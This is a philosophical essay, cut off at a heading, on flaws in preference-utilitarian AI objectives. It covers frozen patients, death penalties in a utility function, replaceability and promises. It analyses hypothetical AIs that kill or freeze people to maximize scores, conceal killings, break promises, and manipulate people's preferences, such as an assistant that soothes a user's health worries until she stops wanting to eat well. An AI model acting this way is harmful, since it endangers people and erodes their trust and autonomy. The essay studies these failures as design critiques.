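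People at first found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Yet these versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, without improving their mental or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, which can also occur in addiction. They also conclude that short-term ratings of the kind used in training overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

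This resembles Parfit's case of the addictive drug, though in a very mild form. If an AI counted only satisfied preferences, it would count supplying company that people increasingly want but enjoy less as a success. The researchers deliberately made the model warmer, but people's attachment to it was a side effect. It is hard to know how long the attachment lasts. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI, so some of the sadness may have been about the study ending.

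In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people recalled an emotional experience, said whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, whatever they had first preferred. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had daily conversations with an AI, and their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

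In the five-minute conversations, the AI was instructed to be supportive and empathetic, and its instructions didn't mention winning people over, so the shift was a side effect. This shift is also the closest this research comes to measuring a change of preference in real people. But a man who has always wanted comfort, and now finds that a chatbot provides it, has learned a new way to get what he wanted. His preferences have changed in a deeper sense if he no longer cares whether his comfort comes from a person. Shi and colleagues suggest that contact with an AI may update people's beliefs about how empathic it can be. Asking people whom they would rather talk to doesn't show whether their answers shifted because of new beliefs or a deeper change in preferences.

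### What a direct test would need

To separate preferences from beliefs, researchers would have to describe complete outcomes to people, including the relevant facts, and ask them to rank the same outcomes before and after months of using an AI. Anna, for example, would rank a dry library, a flooded library and a stadium instead of saying which building she supports. A comparison group that didn't use the AI would show how rankings change without it. The researchers would then have to repeat the questions several years later, because even strong effects on opinion can mostly fade within months. No study of this kind seems to exist, least of all for a deployed system trained on its users' ratings.

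Asking people only at the end whether they are satisfied would not be enough, because they would also say yes if an AI had persuaded them to like the world as it is.

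## Frozen or unconscious people: when no current preference can be found

An AI can usually find out what people want by asking them or by watching what they do. Neither works with a person whose brain has stopped. The commenter arbimote raised this problem against Armstrong's proposal, using the example of cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The argument has three premises:

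1. The AI counts only the preferences people have when it makes a decision.
2. A frozen person has no preferences.
3. The AI will sometimes freeze a person to save her life.

So once the AI has frozen her, it may disregard her completely, including her wish to wake up.

The objection was to Armstrong's phrase "current expected human utility". Wei Dai's U′ sums over the people who exist at the moment of decision, which arguably includes a frozen woman. But being included doesn't help her much if she has no preferences at that moment, because there is then no number to enter for her in the sum.

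### A patient whom the AI plans to wake

Suppose Lena is dying of a cancer that doctors will be able to cure in eighty years. Reviving her is worth 50 points to her and takes 3 points from other people. Leaving her frozen scores 0.

| When the AI decides | Lena's points for revival | Other people's points | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before freezing her | 50 | −3 | 47 | Plans to revive her |
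| While she is frozen | None | −3 | −3 | Leaves her frozen |

This is another case of time inconsistency, because the AI always knew what revival would cost and how much Lena wanted it. It rejects its own plan only because it no longer counts her 50 points.

If freezing Lena also takes 1 point from other people, a naive AI freezes her and never wakes her, which scores −1 by the values it started with. A foresighted AI predicts that it would leave her in the freezer, so it lets her die and avoids losing the point. If the AI can bind itself, for example with a timer that starts the revival whatever its goal is by then, it scores 50 − 3 − 1 = 46.

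Binding is much easier to justify here than in Anna's case, because Lena has no contrary wish for the AI to override while she is frozen, and she will probably be glad when she wakes. The only people who lose anything are those who bear the burden.

Wei Dai expected the AI to fix its goal permanently. If it does so before freezing Lena, it will wake her, but if it does so while she is frozen, her own wishes will never count again. People already frozen when somebody switches the AI on would be in this second position from the start.

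### When other people's concern is enough

In the comments on Wei Dai's post, Robin Hanson described his moral theory as a kind of deal, in which creatures get weight because they have something to offer, or because others who have something to offer care about them. Lena can't offer anything while she is frozen, so she would get weight only if people who can, such as any friends she still has, care about her.

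Let $s$ be the points other people give to Lena's revival for her sake, and $c$ the points they would lose from it. An AI that ignores Lena's own preference revives her only if $s$ is greater than $c$. Suppose ten relatives give 1 point each and $c$ is 3. At first $s$ is 10, well above $c$. But the relatives will die too, and U′ doesn't count the dead. If $s$ halves every twenty-five years, it falls below 3 after about 43 years and is only about 1 when the cure arrives.

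The sympathy of strangers may last longer. If a million people each care about her by a hundred-thousandth of a point, that also makes 10, and the next generation may feel the same. This would probably save Lena as long as the burden of reviving her is below 10 points. But if the burden rises to 12, the AI leaves her frozen, even though revival is worth 50 to her. An AI that also counted her own preference would revive her at any burden below 60.

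The philosopher Hershenov similarly argues that certain accounts of human dignity give us no reason to cure people whom dementia has left childlike or comatose, even if we could. U′ has the same defect if unconscious people have no preferences, because a patient who loses consciousness also loses her own preference to recover.

### Preferences that a sleeping person still has

The natural reply is that the second premise is false, since a mother absorbed in a game of chess still wants her child to be safe. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Desires You're Not Thinking About at the Moment* argued that the desires someone is experiencing are a poor measure of moral standing because they leave out things we would like to include. An AI that counted only those desires would disregard most people while they slept.

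The philosopher David Boonin relies on this distinction in *A Defense of Abortion*. According to *Boonin's Defense of the Sentience Criterion* (Flannagan, 2009), he calls a desire occurrent if you are consciously entertaining it, and dispositional if you have it now but aren't thinking about it. His example of a dispositional desire is wanting to live beyond the next evening. He suspected that his readers already wanted this when they began his sentence, although few would have been thinking about it.

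On this view, Lena still wants to wake up because the wish is stored in the structure of her brain. Her 50 points stay in the sum, so the total is 47 before and after freezing, and the AI keeps to its plan without needing a binding commitment.

Boonin holds that killing people is wrong largely because it thwarts their desire to preserve their future. He includes dispositional desires so that this account protects people in temporary comas, who aren't consciously desiring anything. He also includes ideal desires, the ones we would have if we were calm and well informed. A thirsty man may want to drink a glass of water that he doesn't know is poisoned, but his ideal desire is to avoid it. Newborns have no concept of their future, but Boonin thinks they have an ideal desire to preserve it, because they are already conscious and their brains can develop further.

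Boonin's critics look for people his account leaves out. In *Defending Abortion Philosophically*, Beckwith imagines two men in comas that will last nine months. Stuart will wake with his memories and skills intact, while Bob will have lost all of his and will have to learn everything again. Boonin accepts that a patient who has lost the entire contents of their brain doesn't have the same right to life as you or I do. Beckwith thinks the difference between the two men doesn't matter morally, and concludes that the right to life comes from the kind of being someone is. The anti-abortion site Secular Pro-Life adds the case of Alice, a baby born in a temporary coma who has never been conscious.

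Flannagan argues, more generally, that Boonin has no adequate reason why a brain's potential should matter only once consciousness has begun. Boonin himself says this restriction needs a reason beyond the fact that it gives him the conclusion he wants.

These objections are less damaging to an AI that follows U′, because it only needs to know whose rankings of histories to add to the sum. Stuart has a ranking, but Bob and Alice don't, and what they come to want will depend on how other people bring them up. The AI could count those later preferences, but counting the later preferences of people who already exist would reward it for persuading them. If it ignores later preferences, its only reason to wake Bob is other people's concern for him. That is hard to accept, since it seems we should wake him for his own sake.

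### From sleep to a bundle of letters

It is also unclear how far the dispositional reply extends. Suppose Lena is in one of the following conditions:

| Lena's condition | What stores her preferences | What it would take to ask her |
|---|---|---|
| Asleep | A working brain | Waking her |
| Under anaesthetic | A working brain that a drug keeps unconscious | Stopping the drug |
| In a reversible coma | An injured brain | Waiting, or treating the injury |
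| Vitrified (cooled to a glass-like state without ice) | A brain with no activity | Repairs that nobody can yet carry out |
| Scanned, then cremated | A computer file | A new brain, or a program that does the same job |
| Known only from her letters | Paper | Guesswork |

The reply works well for the first three cases. Sleep and anaesthesia differ mainly in whether someone else has to act before the person wakes, and it would be strange if her preferences depended on that. A coma patient may need more help, but the treatment only lets her express wishes she already had.

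It probably works for a well-preserved vitrified brain too. Lena may be disposed to say "wake me" even if nobody ever repairs her, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. But if the surgeons have to guess at missing connections, some of what she wants afterwards will come from their guesses rather than from a disposition she already had. The more they have to guess, the less sense it makes to say that she wanted those things all along.

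It is unclear what the reply implies about the scan. We can say that a preference is a pattern, whether tissue or a file stores it. Or we can say that the file is only a record of what Lena wanted, like a very detailed diary. A vitrified brain is just as inactive as the file, so inactivity can't be the difference. Preference utilitarianism doesn't settle which view is right, because it assumes we already know who has preferences.

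Lena's letters may prove that she wanted to live, but they are evidence of a past preference. An AI that acts on them gives weight to past preferences, which *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* treats as a separate question. The same is true if the AI revives a frozen Lena only because of what she wanted before she was frozen.

### Why the law can't draw the line

"Dead" isn't a sharp category either, so the AI would still face unclear cases if it counted everybody who isn't dead. The model statute in the United States, as quoted in *Physicians Suggest Small But Important Update to Standards for Determining Death* (Springston, 2023), counts a person as dead after either the "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or the irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem.

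Whether a loss of function is irreversible depends on what medicine can do. *A Groundbreaking Scientific Discovery Shows That We Can Reverse Death* (Landhuis, 2026) describes a life-support system called OrganEx, which researchers connected to pigs that had been dead for an hour. It reversed some of the cellular changes associated with death, and the pigs' hearts restarted. Doctors can't yet use it on people. But if somebody revives Lena in eighty years, the loss of her functions was never irreversible, and the doctors who pronounced her dead were mistaken.

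One proposed solution is to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". A function has stopped permanently if it won't restart by itself and nobody will restart it. For example, if a patient has asked not to be resuscitated, doctors can pronounce him dead when his heart stops, even though they could still revive him.

This may be a sensible rule for a hospital, but it would be a bad one for an AI, because whether Lena's condition is permanent depends on what the AI decides. The rule would justify either decision. If the AI leaves her in the freezer, she is dead under the rule and it has wronged nobody, and if it revives her, she was alive all along and it was right to count her.

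The legal debate hasn't produced an agreed wording. In 2023, the American College of Physicians recommended "permanent" for the loss of circulation but wanted to keep "irreversible" for the loss of brain function. The Uniform Law Commission's June 2023 draft of the *Determination of Death Act* offered the two words as alternatives. The version with "permanent" would have replaced the loss of all brain functions with permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center objected in *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* that someone in a coma has brain activity and is still alive. The commission paused the revision after receiving comments from 41 organizations.

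The argument has since moved to transplants. In *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, Stein (2026) reported in November on new guidelines for a procedure that keeps blood flowing through a donor's organs. The dead donor rule lets surgeons take vital organs only from people who have died, and forbids killing a patient to get them. Smith (2026) criticizes the new guidelines in *New Organ Transplant Rule Allows Organ Procurement Surgeons to Cause Brain Death*, arguing that they let surgeons cause the condition that makes a donor count as dead.

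Whether someone counts as dead can also depend on where they are. Bernat (2023) writes in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* that the original statute was meant partly to make state laws more uniform. But the states adopted different versions, and BioEdge notes that a person can be dead in one state and alive in another. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, brain-dead. Her family flew her to New Jersey, which lets families reject such a declaration on religious grounds. Her body kept growing there, and it was 2018 before everybody agreed that she was dead. An AI that relied on state law would have stopped counting her as alive in California and started again when she reached New Jersey.

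### Merkle's criterion and the state of cryonics

In *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a definition of death that doesn't depend on the equipment in a particular hospital. Under this definition, which his web page *Information-Theoretic Death* explains, a person is dead if the structures that encode her memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them even in principle. A computer that falls from a seventh-floor window stops working, but its disk still holds everything needed to restore it. Cremation destroys the information itself, like burning the disk and stirring the ashes.

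By this criterion, a well-preserved Lena is alive in the freezer. The page also compares a complete description of a mind to a music file, so a good enough scan would presumably count too, but the letters would not. *Does Personal Identity Survive Cryopreservation?* argues that we don't need to be able to define identity to tell when it is irretrievably lost, because only a limited number of structures could encode memory and personality.

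But what is recoverable "in principle" depends on the limits of future technology, so an AI would have to work with a probability $p$ that Lena's wishes have survived. If reviving her succeeds exactly when they have, the attempt is worth $50p - 3$, which is positive if $p$ is more than 6%.

It is hard to say whether the chance is that high, since nobody has ever revived a cryonics patient. Merkle's 1992 paper acknowledged that freezing does damage that medicine couldn't reverse then, and it still can't. Researchers have since found better ways to preserve structure. In 2015 they stored whole rabbit and pig brains using a chemical fixative followed by deep cooling. They reported that the connections between nerve cells remained intact, although the tissue was dead. *Will Cryonics Work?* also cites a rabbit kidney that recovered from vitrification and experiments in which simple organisms kept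 their memories.

That page concludes that no scientific argument against cryonics survives even brief scrutiny, which is far too confident. Preserving a kidney doesn't show that memories can be preserved, because a kidney has none. And as the sceptical post *Cryonics As Untested Medical Procedure* points out, we shouldn't expect to get a procedure right when we can't test whether it worked. *Reading the Unreadable* draws a more hopeful comparison with the scrolls charred by Vesuvius, which people can now partly read. But the people reading the scrolls know the language and can tell when they have found a sentence, whereas nobody yet knows how to identify a person's preferences from the structure of their brain.

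Merkle's criterion and the dispositional reply can also give different results. *Matters of Life and Death*, from an archive of writing on cryonics, suggests that future doctors might repair a patient who had lost most or all of his memories and describe him as having to relearn everything, not as having died. This patient is in the same position as Bob. Society could reasonably decide that he is alive, but the AI would still have no preference of his to count.

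### If people whom the AI could rebuild still count

If we accept this and let the AI count anyone it could rebuild accurately, Lena is safe, but the current-preference rule becomes rather different.

Scans can turn past preferences into current ones. Ines, from the earlier example, changes her mind about most things in 2045. If a clinic scanned her in 2040 and she is still alive in 2070, the AI has two sets of her current preferences to satisfy. A man who stored a thousand scans of himself would count a thousand times. The AI could count each person only once, but then it would have to choose between the preferences in Ines's scan and the ones she holds in 2070.

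Frozen people also never change their minds. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* discusses whether a preference should count for more the longer someone holds it. If it should, Lena's wishes after a century frozen would count for more than the wishes of people who lived through that century and reconsidered theirs.

An AI might even freeze people for this reason. Because Anna will turn against the library tomorrow, a foresighted AI builds the stadium, which scores 2. If it froze her tonight instead, her preference for the library would continue to count and the library would stay. This would score 10 minus the strength of her objection to being frozen, so freezing her would be better if that objection were worth less than 8 points. Most people would object far more strongly than that, but a religious man who would rather die than lose his faith might not, and the AI could freeze him to preserve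 it.

Incomplete records would bring back the problem of persuasion in another form. Suppose Lena's letters fit both a woman who would rate the world at 4 and one who would rate it at 9. An AI that counts the preferences people would have after it rebuilt them gains 5 points by rebuilding Lena as the more contented woman.

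## Would a penalty for death repair the rule?

Armstrong proposed that an AI that ignores its own effect on preferences should also lose a large number of points for each death, and he expected this to "do the trick". He didn't explain why the AI needed the penalty, and at first it seems redundant. If the AI counts current preferences, killing a woman who wants to live already loses it points, because she ranks histories in which it kills her far below the others. Her current preferences count even though she won't be alive afterwards. Armstrong's rule also doesn't reward the mass replacement that worried Wei Dai about the whole-history rule, U.

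### Whom the penalty would protect

The penalty does add protection for people who don't much mind dying. Suppose a depressed man's preference to go on living counts for only 1 point, and three neighbours would each gain 1 point from having his flat. If nobody else cares whether he lives, killing him raises the total by 2 points without the penalty. With a penalty of 100, it lowers the total by 98. A newborn baby has no preferences about its own future. Its parents' wishes will usually protect it, but if it is an orphan, the penalty may be its only protection.

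The penalty also protects people whose later preferences would conflict with the AI's current goal. Suppose the eleven people in a village would together lose 60 points, by today's values, if a stadium replaced their library. One of them, Karl, will want the stadium so badly tomorrow that the AI will then build it. A foresighted AI that can't lock in its current goal could save those 60 points by killing Karl tonight. If he values his life at 50 points, killing him gains 10 points without the penalty and loses 90 with it.

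Other people's preferences may also outweigh an ordinary wish to live. The philosopher R. G. Frey imagined millions of people who intensely desire your death. He found it implausible that your own desire would outweigh all of theirs, and asked on what grounds a preference theorist could leave theirs out. Nobody gives any weight to a rapist's desire to rape, he noted, but a theory that counts preferences needs a principle for excluding it. The death term avoids this question by letting the AI count every preference while still counting heavily against killing, though it must be set high enough to outweigh the preferences in favor.

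### A finite penalty

Suppose an act would give 1,000 people 0.2 points each, perhaps by shortening their walk to work, and would kill one woman who values her life at 50 points. The gains add up to 200. Subtracting her 50 points and a penalty of 100 still leaves a net gain of 50, so the AI kills her.

More generally, if $n$ people gain $g$ points each, the victim values her life at $v$ and the penalty is $D$, the AI goes ahead whenever

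$$ng > v + D$$

With a penalty of 100, the AI needs more than 750 people whose walk it can shorten. Raising the penalty to a million raises this number to only about five million. If the AI can do the same small favour for eight billion people, it gains 1.6 billion points, so the penalty would have to be roughly that large to outweigh the gain.

But a penalty that large would rule out ordinary small risks. Suppose the penalty is 2 billion points, and the AI could drive to fetch a birthday cake that would give ten people 1 point each. The trip is worth making only if the chance of a fatal accident is below one in 200 million, and a drive of a few miles is probably riskier than that. A penalty low enough to allow the trip would also let the AI kill someone to save everyone in the world a few minutes' walk.

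### Absolute priority

Christian Szegedy, in the comments on Wei Dai's post, thought that killing one moral agent should outweigh any gain in convenience, however many agents enjoy it. No finite penalty can guarantee this, so he suggested giving each option two scores, one for how immoral it is and one for how well it satisfies preferences overall. The AI would compare options by the first score and use the second only to break ties, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter of two words only when their first letters match.

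Nick Tarleton replied that tiny differences in the probability of killing would then override everything else in any realistic case. Two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the AI would hardly ever reach the second score. If making a cure for migraine raised the chance of a fatal factory accident by one in ten billion, the AI wouldn't make it. Tarleton added that people don't seem to give life this kind of priority. We drive to the shop for convenience, and think it's fine for others to do so, although driving puts us and other people at real risk of death.

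Szegedy answered that risking a life isn't the same as killing. Airlines weigh the cost of safety measures against the lives they would save, and he guessed that a measure costing more than about 7 million dollars per life saved wouldn't be considered reasonable. But most people think it would be wrong to kill a healthy person and give his organs to five dying patients.

On this view, an absolute ban would cover killing and a finite penalty would cover risk. But it is hard to say where killing ends and risk begins. If the ban applied to any act with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone, the AI could perform a billion acts at half that risk, which would kill 500 people on average.

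Tarleton also doubted that the distinction would matter much for an AI that was effectively omniscient and omnipotent. A human driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, but an AI with perfect foresight would know that a particular trip would kill a particular cyclist, and it's not clear how setting off would differ from killing him. Szegedy thought omniscience and omnipotence were self-contradictory and that thinking about beings with them was a waste of time. But the objection also applies to an AI that is far less than omniscient. An AI that plans a national railway can be almost certain that some workers will die building it, even if it can't tell which ones.

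Even with perfect foresight, one difference would remain, which is that anyone who kills a healthy person for his organs needs the victim for the plan to work, whereas the driver would be just as happy if the cyclist had stayed at home. Tarleton thought expected utility could accommodate our reaction to the organ case by giving a low value to outcomes in which somebody kills a bystander for organs. He suspected that this reaction came mainly from concerns such as public trust. Szegedy then asked whether it would be acceptable for an AI to kill random people for a good overall effect if it convinced the public that they had died in accidents.

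That is a strong objection to Tarleton's explanation, because concealment would remove the loss of trust and most people would still be horrified. It also applies to a finite penalty. An AI that hid its killings would still lose 100 points for each one, but it would avoid the fear and anger that otherwise count against killing.

### Which deaths count

Armstrong's penalty was for "deaths", which could mean all deaths or only those that the AI causes.

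Suppose the penalty counts every death in the history that the AI is ranking. A mortal person adds one death to the count whether the AI kills them tonight or they die in bed at ninety, so the penalty doesn't discourage the AI from killing them. The AI can lower the count only if some people never die or are never born. If it can postpone death indefinitely, it will keep a woman of 94 alive in pain even though dying is worth 20 points to her, because her death would lose it 100 points.

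If the AI can't postpone death, every birth adds 100 points of penalty, since everyone born will die. The AI would therefore work against a couple who would gain 30 points from having a child. It would even have a reason to kill people before they became parents. Killing a young man who would have had two children prevents two later deaths and so avoids 200 points of penalty, far more than the 50 points he might assign to his own life.

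A penalty that covered only deaths in the coming year would avoid most of this, because a child born this year will probably survive the year. But the AI would still keep the 94-year-old woman alive, one year at a time, and it could escape the penalty by using a poison that takes thirteen months to work.

The designers might exempt deaths that people want. This would let the old woman die, but it would also give the AI a new reason to change what people want. If the penalty is raised to 200, killing the woman whose death would shorten 1,000 people's walk to work scores 200 − 50 − 200 = −50, so she is safe. But if the AI first persuades her to want to die, the exemption applies. By her present preferences, the whole plan then scores 200 − 50 = 150, minus the weight she gives to not being persuaded. The rest of Armstrong's proposal was meant to remove this kind of incentive.

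If only the deaths that the AI causes count, it needs an account of causing. The obvious test, whether the person would have died if the AI had done nothing, can go badly wrong. A philosopher who commented on Peter Singer's work gave the example of a parent who takes a little while to strap a child into a car seat. Often, when the seat saves the child in a crash, the car was in the other vehicle's path only because of that delay, so the test implies that the parent caused the crash by strapping the child in.

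Anything a powerful AI does will similarly change who is on which road at what moment, which will lead to some deaths and prevent others. If the AI is penalized for the deaths it leads to and gets no credit for those it prevents, its safest choice is to do nothing. If it does get credit, it can kill one healthy person for his organs, save five others and come out 400 points ahead.

The case of Lena, whom the AI could freeze until doctors can cure her cancer, raises a further problem. If freezing counts as death, the AI loses 100 points for freezing her and none for letting the cancer kill her. Revival is worth only 50 points to her, so the AI lets her die. If freezing doesn't count as death, an AI that would score higher with somebody out of the way can freeze that person instead of killing them, however large the penalty is. In the original example with 1,000 people, freezing the woman raises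 the AI's score from 50 to 150, if she minds staying frozen for ever as much as she minds dying.

The penalty also gives the dead no weight in later decisions. Suppose the AI kills a woman who wanted the forest near her town to outlive her. It loses the 100 points whatever it then does with the forest, and her wish no longer counts under the current-preference rule. The penalty may make an AI reluctant to let people die, but the AI's goal still changes when they do.

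When arbimote raised the freezing case, Armstrong conceded that he shouldn't have mentioned deaths, because the subject needed separate treatment, which he didn't attempt in that discussion.

### Singer on killing and replacement

In *Taking Life*, a chapter from the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) explains, without a separate penalty for death, why killing a person is especially wrong. People who are aware of themselves as existing over time usually want to go on living, and killing them thwarts that preference. A conscious being with no preferences about its future loses nothing it wanted if killed painlessly.

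Singer considers such beings replaceable, meaning that creating another with an equally pleasant life can make up for the death. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen had used this idea to defend eating bacon, arguing that there would be no pigs if nobody ate them. Singer replies that the argument can't justify factory farms, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit. He also accepts that it must apply to humans at a similar mental level. He imagines parents who have a clone of each child reared as an organ donor, with a mind that never develops beyond an infant's. He finds it hard to see how someone could defend eating meat this way and still object to rearing the clones.

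An AI that follows the current-preference rule without a death term could kill such a being without even replacing it, as long as nobody else objected. But there may be fewer of these beings than Singer supposed. Gruen, another commentator, pointed out that a cow walking towards greener grass wants something she can get only by staying alive. Singer replied on the National Humanities Center website (2011) that a limited view of the future could make painless killing wrong, but less seriously wrong than killing someone with a clearer and longer view.

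The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had objected that people are replaceable too if preferences are what count. If other people's preferences can outweigh your desire to live, he asked, why can't new preferences created to take its place outweigh it too? An AI following U would use this reasoning to justify replacing everyone.

Singer answers that satisfying a preference somebody already has is very different from creating one in order to satisfy it. We give water to thirsty people, but we don't make ourselves thirsty because there is plenty of water. We may take a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but only because we already want the pleasure. He therefore compares creating a preference to entering a debit in a ledger. Satisfying the preference merely cancels the debit, so new people's satisfied preferences can't make up for the thwarted preferences of the dead. This is close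 to Fehige's doctrine and has the same awkward consequence. Everyone dies with some wishes unfulfilled, so on this view every life leaves a debit, and it would have been better if none of us had been born.

Singer calls this a serious objection. He imagines a universe of people who have rich lives full of love, work and discovery but can't satisfy all their desires. He thinks it is obviously better than a universe without sentient life, and to explain why, he adds a kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences. He admits that this gives up a great advantage of theories with only one value, which is that they don't require weighing one value against another.

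The ledger also does little to protect the woman whose death would shorten other people's walk to work. Leslie Francis, another commentator, argued that other satisfactions must be able to outweigh a debit even if they don't cancel it, and Singer agreed. The 1,000 people already exist and want a shorter walk, so shortening it removes debits already in the ledger. The ledger rules out replacement, as the current-preference rule already does, but it doesn't stop the AI from sacrificing one person for many existing people.

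### McMahan's objections and his alternative

McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that the ledger model fails even as an answer to replacement. Thirst is a special case, he says, because we care about quenching it only if we are going to stay alive. Other desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see one's children grow up, give us a reason to stay alive. We begin life without such desires. If acquiring and satisfying them only brought us back to zero, on a purely preference-based view nobody could be well off and no life would be worth living.

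McMahan also thinks Singer's second kind of value leads to a dilemma. If it can outweigh thwarted preferences, the happiness of enough new people can outweigh one person's desire to live, so people are replaceable, though perhaps not one for one. If thwarted preferences always take priority, it is wrong to have children, because every child will have some preferences thwarted. The death term leads to much the same dilemma, since large enough numbers can outweigh a finite penalty and an absolute penalty forbids almost everything.

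Singer has since given up preference utilitarianism for hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts pleasure and suffering. He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek returned to replaceability in a 2014 book, but McMahan finds their discussion brief and inconclusive. McMahan argues that Singer's move to hedonism makes no difference to whether people are replaceable, which depends on whether a theory gives a reason to benefit people by creating them. A theory that counts only the pleasures or preferences of people who will exist anyway never implies that anyone should be replaced. But it also implies that, apart from the effects on others, there is nothing wrong with creating a child whose life will be pure misery. The current-preference rule has the same fault, because the child doesn't exist when the AI decides. A penalty for all deaths would count against creating the child, but just as heavily against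 creating a happy one.

McMahan concludes that the best protection is a moral constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He doesn't think the constraint is absolute, but he expects it to be strong enough that replacing a person is never permissible in practice. He acknowledges that this means rejecting utilitarianism.

For an AI, a constraint of this kind would work better than a penalty for all deaths. It limits what the AI may do to people instead of making it minimize deaths, so it gives the AI no reason to prevent births or to keep the 94-year-old woman alive. It is also close to what Szegedy wanted when he said that the AI should evaluate the whole process and not just the final outcome. But the designers would still have to specify what counts as killing, how much risk the AI may impose, and how extreme a situation must be before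 the constraint no longer applies.

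## Promises and instructions from the past

Suppose Nora, a 70-year-old retired engineer, is the only person who still understands an old dam. An AI asks her to spend a year repairing it and promises in return to leave her orchard standing for fifty years. She repairs the dam. Keeping the orchard, including after her death, is worth 15 points to her, and houses on the land would be worth 12 points to other people.

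If the AI follows the current-preference rule, U′, it gives a promise no weight of its own. What the AI told Nora affects a later decision only if someone alive then cares about it. Sooner or later, the living will gain more from breaking some promise than from keeping it, and the AI will break it, even if it foresaw this when it gave its word. People who understand how the AI works therefore can't rely on its promises, or on instructions people give it to bind its later choices.

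How serious this is depends on what has happened to Nora in the meantime.

| Nora, ten years later | Points for the orchard | Points for houses | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still wants the promise kept | 15 | 12 | Keeps the orchard |
| Has changed her mind | 0 | 12 | Builds houses |
| Has died | None | 12 | Builds houses |
| Has stopped caring because of the AI | 0 | 12 | Builds houses |

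If Nora still wants the orchard, the AI keeps its promise, but only because of her preference. If the town grows and the houses become worth 18 points, the AI cuts down the trees even though she still wants them. Any utilitarian who weighs each act separately has this problem with promises, whether or not preferences change.

The argument is weakest if she has changed her mind, because a person can normally waive a promise made to her. The AI ought to ask her first, but she would presumably release it. If she has died, the argument holds in full, because she never released the AI and she wanted the trees to outlive her.

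It also holds if the AI changed her. A borrower who gets his creditor drunk and talks him into forgiving a debt still owes the money. U′ gives the AI no reason to plan this kind of manipulation, since replacing the orchard with houses loses 3 points by Nora's present values. But if years of conversation with the AI happen to leave her indifferent to her trees, the AI will treat that indifference like any other when it next makes a decision.

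### Holding people to what they used to want

The second case becomes harder if someone asks in advance not to be released. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

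Parfit reports the common view that people of sound mind can always release others from a commitment, whatever its wording. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The exception is when something clouds a person's judgment, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked you to keep from him. Nothing clouds the Russian's judgment, so his wife can think he is unable to release her only if she believes that she made her promise to somebody else, the young man she married, and that her husband is merely a later self of his.

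This reasoning doesn't help an AI in the wife's position. If the young man has ceased to exist, U′ no longer counts him. If he still exists, he now wants to keep the land. Either way, the AI agrees to revoke the document unless the peasants' wish for the land outweighs his wish to keep it, in which case it refuses for a reason unrelated to the promise.

Parfit also notices that we can promise to help someone and all of her later selves, but it is less clear that we can bind our own later selves. Still, he points out that if a man says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning, we can more plausibly reply that it was him. An AI that follows U′, remembers its promise to Nora, and runs a town that depends on her dam has no better excuse than this man, even though its goal in 2070 differs from its goal in 2030.

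The philosopher Richard Brandt described a sceptic who rebelled against a religious upbringing and for most of his life wanted nobody to call a priest when he was dying. On his deathbed, he weakens and asks for one. We might say that fear has clouded his judgment, or that he wants the priest only if he is not merely confused. Sarch (2013), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, answers that we can describe the case so that his wish has no such condition.

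R. M. Hare called a preference now-for-now if it is about the time at which a person has it, like wanting a cup of tea now. The sceptic's lifelong wish is a now-for-then preference, which he has at one time about another. His wish for a priest is then-for-then, because he has it on his deathbed and it is about his deathbed. Hare suggested that we could define the greatest happiness as the maximal satisfaction of now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, so that the happiest man is the one who most has, at all times, what he prefers at those times. By this standard, we should call the priest.

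That seems right to me neither as a proof nor as a complete theory, and it has a cost for commitments.

A promise usually serves a now-for-then preference, such as Nora's wish today that her orchard be standing in forty years. If such preferences never count in themselves, a promise can protect people only when they would have got what they wanted without it.

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with a more ordinary example of temptation. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An AI that follows U′ places the order, while one that follows her initial preferences refuses and would still refuse twenty years later.

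Neither response seems right, because her second request could mean two things. She may be hungry at eleven at night and regret the request by morning, or she may have thought it over for a month. The assistant could distinguish these cases fairly well by waiting a day before dropping the rule, since most cravings would pass by then but a considered change of mind would remain. A waiting period wouldn't settle the Russian's case, since he could repeat his request every day for years.

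Carroll and colleagues describe a version that a waiting period wouldn't catch either. The assistant, trained to increase Alice's future satisfaction, learns that soothing her health worries works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, though the earlier Alice might have been horrified. Because the assistant brought about its own release, it seems reasonable not to let it rely on that release. But somebody would have to establish whether Alice would have changed her mind anyway.

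### Whether a past preference counts at all

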